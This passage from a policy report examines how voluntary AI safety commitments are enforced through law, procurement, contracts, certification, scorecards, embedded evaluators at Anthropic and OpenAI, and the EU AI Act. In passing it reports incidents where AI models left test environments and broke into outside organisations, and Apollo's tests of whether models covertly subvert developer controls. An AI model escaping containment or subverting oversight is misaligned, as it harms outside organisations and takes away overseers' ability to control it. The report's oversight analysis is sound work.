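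The law is easiest to apply to precise claims about the present. If a company tells customers that outside experts test every major model before release, and some models aren't tested, a regulator can prove the claim false. OpenAI's promise of "a very high standard for alignment" would be much harder to enforce because nobody can say exactly what would break it. A company may also change its policy without deceiving anyone, especially if it announces the change, as Anthropic does when it revises its thresholds. It faces more legal risk if it drops a practice but keeps advertising it.

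This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise in vaguer terms. It also does little for people who never bought the product, such as someone whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack, because the developer's claims did not mislead them into buying anything. Investors have separate protection. Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had crossed its research threshold, and a materially false statement in such a filing can lead to enforcement and lawsuits.

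### What federal buyers ask of suppliers

For a few years, the US government made parts of NIST's voluntary Secure Software Development Framework a condition of selling software to federal agencies. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested to following practices drawn from the framework. In 2024, agencies began collecting a standard form, which the producer's chief executive or a delegate had to sign.

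On the form, producers stated that they built software in secure environments, tried to get components from trusted sources, kept records of where those components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. This was self-attestation, so nobody outside the company had to verify the answers. Signing still carried legal risk, because knowingly making a false statement to the federal government can be a crime.

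The requirement covered software in general, including cloud services, so it applied to many AI products, but it barely applied to the models inside them. The form was based on the ordinary SSDF, not on the AI profile, and did not cover poisoned training data, the protection of weights or tests of a model's behaviour. The company that fine-tuned a chatbot for several banks could have signed it truthfully without checking whether the model revealed customers' addresses.

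OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB criticised the old rules as "unproven and burdensome" and said they had neglected insecure hardware. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write attestation into the federal purchasing regulations.

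Agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and develop security policies suited to their own risks, according to an article on Mondaq. They may still use the form but no longer have to. Morrison Foerster (2026) expects this to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. One agency can now ask AI suppliers for the tasks in SP 800-218A, which would be more useful than the old form, but another can ask for very little.

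The government can also use its buying power to punish a company for reasons unrelated to secure development. Since February 2026, the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic over its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress traces the dispute to negotiations over a contract for classified systems. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious".

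### Contracts and negligence

A private customer can make a voluntary expectation binding by putting it in a contract. A bank buying a chatbot could require the seller to follow specific tasks in the NIST profile, retest the model before every update and report serious flaws within two days. If the seller then shipped an untested update, the bank could cancel the contract or claim damages. A small shop buying the same chatbot probably has to accept the seller's standard terms, which often limit the seller's liability.

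People with no contract may be able to sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A voluntary framework can help them show what reasonable care looks like. If the company retrained the chatbot without retesting it, and the chatbot then revealed a customer's address, that person's lawyer could point out that NIST recommends retesting a model after retraining. Departing from the guidance would not prove negligence by itself, since NIST leaves developers free to adapt it.

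Following common industry practice is not a complete defence against liability. In a 1932 American case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable for not having working ones. A court could similarly find that AI developers as a group test too little.

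Governments can strengthen the incentive to follow voluntary guidance by rewarding companies that do. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a business that reasonably follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches.

The hardest part of a negligence case is often showing that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A claimant would need evidence that another round of testing would probably have found the flaw. If a criminal used the model in an attack, the developer could also argue that the criminal was responsible, or would have succeeded with another tool.

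### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Versions of most of these means exist in all three countries, but they differ in strength.

| Means | United Kingdom | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Licences for controlled technology | Permits for controlled technology | Permits for controlled technology |
| Purchasing | Basic security certification for some government contracts | Federal rules on automated decisions, which departments can pass on to suppliers | Security terms in government contracts |
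| Misleading claims to consumers | Regulator can fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue | Regulator can ask a court to stop the practice |
| Contract and negligence | Yes | Yes, with separate civil-law rules in Quebec | Yes |

Britain probably has the strongest tool against broken promises, because its competition authority can impose fines itself. British consumer law also bans businesses from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. None of the purchasing measures in the table is a general requirement that suppliers build and test AI models securely.

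Export controls would give Britain, Canada and Singapore much less power than they give the United States, because the leading developers are mostly American. A British or Singaporean order could not stop a company in California from launching a model, although Canada would have more influence over a developer based there, such as Cohere. The American order cut off access to Fable 5 for users in all three countries, and their governments had no say in when it was restored.

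## How compliance is checked and what the checks have found

Voluntary expectations get their force from consequences, which mostly depend on someone finding out that a developer has not done what it promised. Regulators, customers and courts seldom see an AI company's internal work, so they rely on checks by other people. This table starts with the methods from which outsiders learn the least.

| Method | What the company provides | Who examines it | What happens on failure | What a good result does not prove |
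|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A signature | Journalists and researchers, if they choose to | Bad publicity | That the company changed anything |
| Structured report | Answers to a standard questionnaire | Anyone who reads it | No penalty | That the answers are true |
| Management-system certificate | Policies, records and staff interviews | A certification body hired by the company | The company must correct serious faults or lose the certificate | That a particular model is safe |
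| Third-party technical test | Access to a model or product | A specialist tester | The company usually decides what to do | How the next version will behave |
| Embedded assessment | Internal models, records and staff time | Assessors working inside the company | Assessors can publish, or complain to executives | That the assessors saw everything important |

### Pledges and questionnaires

When companies signed the White House commitments of 2023, nobody set up a way to monitor compliance or to tell the public what each company had done. Journalists and academics were left to check, and they could mostly see only what the companies chose to publish.

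Companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code can also answer a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD launched this reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions include how a company identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, deals with incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD asks companies to update their answers every year.

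The OECD publishes companies' answers without verifying them, and a company faces no penalty for leaving out an awkward fact. The common format still helps, because a reader can compare two companies' answers to the same question and notice what one omitted. A written answer is also more specific than a signature, so a former employee who knows it is false can contradict it more easily.

### Certifying a management system

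ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what they describe.

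A company must correct any serious fault the auditors find before it can get the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw them. National accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers, and a companion standard from July 2025 describes the expertise that certifiers need. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and several large cloud companies hold certificates for particular services.

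A certificate is better evidence than a questionnaire because an outside auditor has compared the organisation's records with its policies. But the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. A company could therefore hold a certificate and still sell an unsafe chatbot, provided it had assessed the risk, put someone in charge of it and reviewed the results. A certificate may also cover only a single product, so buyers need to check its scope. They usually don't see the auditors' report.

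### Testing by outsiders

Singapore tried a more direct method in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Over the next few months, the pairs tested real applications in fields such as health care and finance. The pilot did not pass or fail anyone. The organisations decided what to fix, and the organisers published the lessons.

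Testers found that deciding what to test took a lot of work, because a serious error in a hospital's summarising tool is very different from one in a bank's chatbot. Few organisations had suitable test data, so the testers often had to create it. They also learned to examine an application's intermediate steps, since the final answer may not show where the error occurred. The pilot covered finished applications rather than frontier models, and its results applied only to the versions tested.

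Frontier developers have used outside testers for longer. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside testers had received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. It named the American and British institutes and three private testers, and said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide which findings to publish.

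### Why assessors moved inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have prevented incidents like the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, one of the private firms that test OpenAI's models, points out that a model may do harm while staff use it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which a tester cannot learn by prompting the model.

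METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a broader assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote private reports for the companies before publishing a joint one.

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The two companies have since carried out their promises very differently.

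### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee.

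METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. But Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories, so METR may have to make redactions it disagrees with.

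Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a defined task. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

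| Assessor | Scope | What it can publish | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Its own assessments, with no veto | Redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports | Redactions of confidential information; use of staff conversations |
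| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a later test of monitoring | Its findings | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only | Redactions; approval of the staff sent; requests for more access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training by examining a model's internal workings | Some findings as the work proceeds | Redactions and requests for delay |

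Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to test, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are specific enough to be disproved. For example, the third would be false if Apollo found one clear attempt at subversion in the records of internal use.

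Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine a few models and some of OpenAI's tests. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about it. This removes much of the benefit of inside access, because the public report will cover only models that outsiders can already use. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee if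 OpenAI withholds access, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. These limits matter because employees can tell an assessor what to look for. A list of approved contacts also gives OpenAI a record of who has been talking to assessors.

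OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is holding the pilots voluntarily, but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise. His argument seems right, though the pilots may still produce useful findings on narrow questions. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

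### Who pays the assessors?

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will cover only the computing costs and provide equipment and temporary workspace. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture, by contrast, is a paid contractor. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that when Anthropic announced it would pay the firm, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

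Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it would give the public less reason to treat Goodfire as a check on the company.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the companies it evaluates. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client would often have to withdraw.

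METR has less authority over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. An examiner works for a regulator that can demand records and order changes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It cannot stop a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR has criticised Anthropic in its published work more than once, which is some evidence of its independence.

### What access revealed at Anthropic

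METR made its first major criticism in May 2026, in a review of the section on automating research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the review had changed.

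The more serious finding concerned the next report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because doubling the rate of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the same document, METR calculated a 1.97-times speed-up on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have described that figure more informatively than "less than two".

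Anthropic had told the public only that its models were improving at less than twice the earlier rate. This was not false, since 1.97 is less than two, but the uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than the 0.03 difference. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures could not establish whether the true value was above or below two.

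METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold on 10 November, almost four months after mid-July. Nobody outside the company could have raised the possibility of an earlier crossing with much confidence from the public report alone.

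METR made these findings before its embedded team had done much work. It collected evidence from 12 August to 29 October, using internal records, test scores for unreleased models and interviews. It did not ask to try the models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. The findings therefore show the value of reading a company's private documents and questioning its researchers, and only indirectly the value of embedding a team there.

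Redactions can limit how well readers can verify an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Readers who accept that reason may still be unable to tell whether METR weighed the evidence well.

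### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Few companies have let assessors in, so most of what the public knows about compliance comes from researchers who score published documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight commitments to create 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they divided the commitment on model weights into three indicators, on cybersecurity, insider threats and restricted access.

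The researchers collected what each company had published up to 31 December 2024, including research papers, safety frameworks and blog posts. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count as evidence.

The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, and all were members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Membership probably helped directly, because two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information.

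Companies did far worse on weight security, averaging 17%. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere.

Wang and colleagues show that a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept their promise to protect model weights. The researchers don't conclude that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its defences. Some of the 11 mostly use other companies' models and have few important weights to protect. The study cannot show whether signing changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without it.

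The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also recommend that each signatory report on its actions, for example after six months. This would take little effort, and it would have shown whether companies had kept many of the commitments on which the study scored them zero.

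### Other scorecards

Three other studies, all from December 2025, addressed different questions. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the quality of the safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting each other's practices.

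Outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute supplements public documents with a survey that companies can answer, and OpenAI described the testing of o3 in its response. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Alibaba Cloud got the lowest, a D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The institute has campaigned to halt superintelligence development, so readers may want to look at the indicators as well as the grades.

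The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as those on training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect harder questions and a different group of companies.

| Study | What it scored | Companies | Result |
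|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | 13% to 83%, average 53% |
| SaferAI | Quality of written safety frameworks | 12 | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices and plans | 8 | D− to C+ |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models and their use | 13 | 14 to 95 out of 100, average 41 |

These scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 83% means it had published something relevant to most of its promises, whereas the best safety framework's 35% is a score against what risk management experts would expect such a document to contain. IBM scored 95 for transparency in 2025 but was among the companies that scored zero for weight security in the earlier study. Those two results are compatible because a company can be open about how it built a model without describing how it guards the weights.

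### Late and missing reports

Companies and their critics disagree about which releases need a test report, so even a count of late reports can be disputed. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling this first release experimental, and published a model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a similar report and said it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

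On a strict count, two of those three releases had late reports and one had no report. Someone who accepts Google's and OpenAI's explanations would count one late report and none missing. Neither count is clearly wrong, because the White House commitments require reports only for "significant" releases and let the companies decide which releases are significant.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments can be counted more reliably, because signatories had to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one.

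### When silence counts as failure

Most of these scores depend on what companies disclose, so some are too low and others too high. A developer that guards its weights extremely well but, on its security team's advice, publishes nothing about how would score zero out of three in Wang and colleagues' study. Another developer could score three by publishing a page about insider threats and restricted access, even if it let half its engineers copy the weights.

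The error is probably largest for security, where secrecy is most legitimate, so a low score for weight security mainly shows that outsiders don't know how well a company protects its model weights. The error is probably smallest for public reporting, where the company promised to publish the document, so a low score there is good evidence that it broke its promise.

Scorecards also reward companies for writing documents. This is partly useful, because critics can hold a company to thresholds it has published, as Anthropic's revisions showed. But a company can raise its score fastest by publishing statements on the indicators it missed, even if its practices stay the same. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring verified evidence separately from unverified statements. A certificate or an assessor's report would then count for more than a blog post, and undisclosed information would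 be marked "unknown" instead of zero.

### Could an accreditation body do better?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so that an auditor would not lose its next job for displeasing a developer.

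An experiment in another industry supports this design. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories reduced their pollution.

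The comparison with AI is limited. Gujarat's auditors measured smoke and waste water against fixed legal limits, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that AI has an equivalent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that can be cleanly confirmed or refuted. An accreditation body could test whether an auditor is competent and free of conflicts, but it could not yet give that auditor an agreed method for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the related point at a conference in October that evaluators who use inconsistent methods produce results that are hard to compare, however good their access.

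This is a reason to begin with questions that have clear answers. An auditor can already establish whether a developer tested the version it released, whether its monitoring covers all internal use, and whether its public risk report matches its private one. Comparing the public and private reports revealed the problem at Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading laboratories. It would test models that companies volunteer, up to 30 days before release, and would resemble the self-regulating body for American stockbrokers. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's testing centre, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". He wants the centre to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones, and wants Congress to pay for government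 teams inside the laboratories. Critics say that publishing tests would help people evade them. Taylor replies that cryptographers publish their algorithms and that doing so improves security. This argument is weaker for AI, because the key stays secret when a cipher is published, whereas a developer can train a model on published questions. NIST's AITE programme already avoids most of this difficulty by keeping only its test data private.

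None of these proposals has to be expensive by the industry's standards. If one embedded assessor costs $500,000 a year, including salary, support and secure equipment, a team of six costs $3 million, and teams at eight developers cost $24 million. The $500,000 is an assumption, but even if the true cost were twice as high, the total of $48 million would be only about a quarter of what RAND says Google spent on training Gemini Ultra. It would also be nearly five times the annual budget of the government's testing centre, so the money would probably have to come from the companies or from Congress.

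Accreditation would add the cost of inspecting the auditors. The American board that oversees the auditors of public companies had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, paid mostly by fees on those companies. That board deals with thousands of companies and hundreds of audit firms, so a body for a few AI developers would need far less. A shortage of people may be a tighter limit than money. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers often want to hire the same specialists a clearinghouse would need. Each new assessor with deep access also increases the risk of leaks or theft.

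Anthropic aims to have its own proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Under any voluntary scheme, as with the federation's opt-in fee, the developer most in need of an audit can decline to join. Government buyers could give such a developer a reason to join. Taylor suggests that federal agencies require evidence from public tests for the AI systems they buy, as they already do for cryptographic products under a validation programme that NIST has run since 1995.

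## What binding rules require that voluntary frameworks do not

Binding law applies to developers whether or not they want to take part. It can let officials demand documents, inspect a model and order a company to withdraw it. The main laws for advanced generative models are the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California and New York, and China's rules on generative AI. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the others were in force by December 2026.

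| Duty | Voluntary frameworks | EU AI Act | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that sign or adopt them | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
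| Testing before release | Expected; the developer picks the tests | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | No set tests; large developers publish their approach and summarise results | Fixed numbers of questions and minimum pass rates |
| Security of weights | Expected; the developer picks the measures | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Large developers describe their own measures and must follow them | General cybersecurity duties |
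| Disclosure | Public reports on significant models | Technical documentation; public summary of training content | Published safety framework; a report with each new model | Filing with the regulator |
| Incident reporting | Seldom with a deadline | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets deadlines | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | Illegal content, plus general cybersecurity incidents |
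| Outside assessment | Encouraged | Expected under the code, with exceptions | Optional; large developers disclose how far they used it | Optional; the company may assess itself |
| Power to inspect | None | Access to the model, including source code | No power to test models | Regulators can inspect and ask about data and algorithms |
| Power to stop a release | None | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Many services must complete a filing before launch; regulators can suspend a service |
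| Penalties | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Orders, suspension, and fines under other laws |

The entries for voluntary frameworks leave out powers that officials hold under other laws, such as the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic. Like the voluntary texts, the European and American laws set no pass mark for testing. The American state laws also give officials no power to stop a release.

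### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Under the AI Act, every "provider" of a general-purpose model (roughly, the developer that puts it on the EU market) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also secure the model.

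A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, security, rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study, with 13 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a model would cross the threshold at about 290 billion parameters.

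Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with less of it. The Commission can therefore also designate models individually, for example after its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert. The panel can raise an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

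The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or to the source code. A provider that refuses can be fined. No government body in the United States or Britain has a comparable right to test a model.

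The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can still launch a model without a licence or approval, and withdrawal won't help much if the weights are already on thousands of computers.

Under the EU's rules, companies that build on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission if they think the model's provider has broken its duties, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A voluntary framework gives them no such right. The company in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a chatbot for several banks, could use this channel if it were in the EU. Under the NIST profile, it would have only whatever rights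 it had negotiated in a contract.

### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The AI Act states its testing duty in one general sentence, which requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. Most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

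The code's safety and security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories write a safety framework, decide which levels of risk they will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

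Providers must comply with the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the code of practice. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both still have all the legal duties. By contrast, a company that declines to sign the White House commitments has no obligations under them.

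This arrangement lets experts revise the details without reopening the law. But developers still define what risk is acceptable, which is also a weakness of purely voluntary frameworks. The European Commission can challenge their definition, but nobody yet knows how far it will go. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, its guidelines on the Act are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

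The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If some facts are missing, they report what they know and record the gaps.

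Each deadline depends on a type of harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. Such near-misses are often the best early warning that a control is weak.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments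 the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI had already notified the AI Office of its models' breach of Hugging Face. But it filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers made the incident public and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may not have broken the law by not filing one.

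In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. The office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models left test environments and broke into outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report. Under a voluntary framework, the office could not have required the companies to provide more.

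Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. The AI Office had about 140 staff before its powers took effect, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has to supervise dozens of developers, some of which employ thousands of people.

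### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

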